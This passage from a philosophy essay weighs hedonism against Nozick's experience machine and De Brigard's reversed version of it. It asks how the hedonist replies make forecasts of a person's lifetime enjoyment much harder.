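All this assumes that enjoyment is good for Nadia. Few people deny that, but many think other things are good for her too. An honest version of the personality verdict might hurt a student and still be good for him, if he learned from it why his friendships keep ending. The best-known argument for this view comes from Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Someone inside would feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend, but would be doing neither. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, and concluded that things matter to them besides how their lives feel from the inside. If he is right, a perfect forecast of Nadia's enjoyment would cover only part of what is good for her.

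Hedonists reply that people may refuse for other reasons. They may fear that the machine will break down, worry about their families or prefer the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this last possibility by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine. When he told them nothing about their lives outside it, nearly half chose to stay. This weakens Nozick's argument, because a reluctance to change could explain some refusals, but just over half of the students still chose to leave. Hedonists can also accept that honest friends and finished novels are good for people, because these tend to bring more pleasure over a lifetime than flattery and daydreams do. On this view, the student who learns why his friends leave is better off because he will have happier friendships later.

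This reply makes a hedonist's forecast much harder, because the forecast must cover total enjoyment over a whole life, including the effects of everything the event leads to or prevents. A stranger who has just come back from a five-minute date with a man can report how pleasant it was, but not whether he would make anyone happy over thirty years. Someone who has been married to him for thirty years could, but she would have to rely on her memory of how happy she had been.
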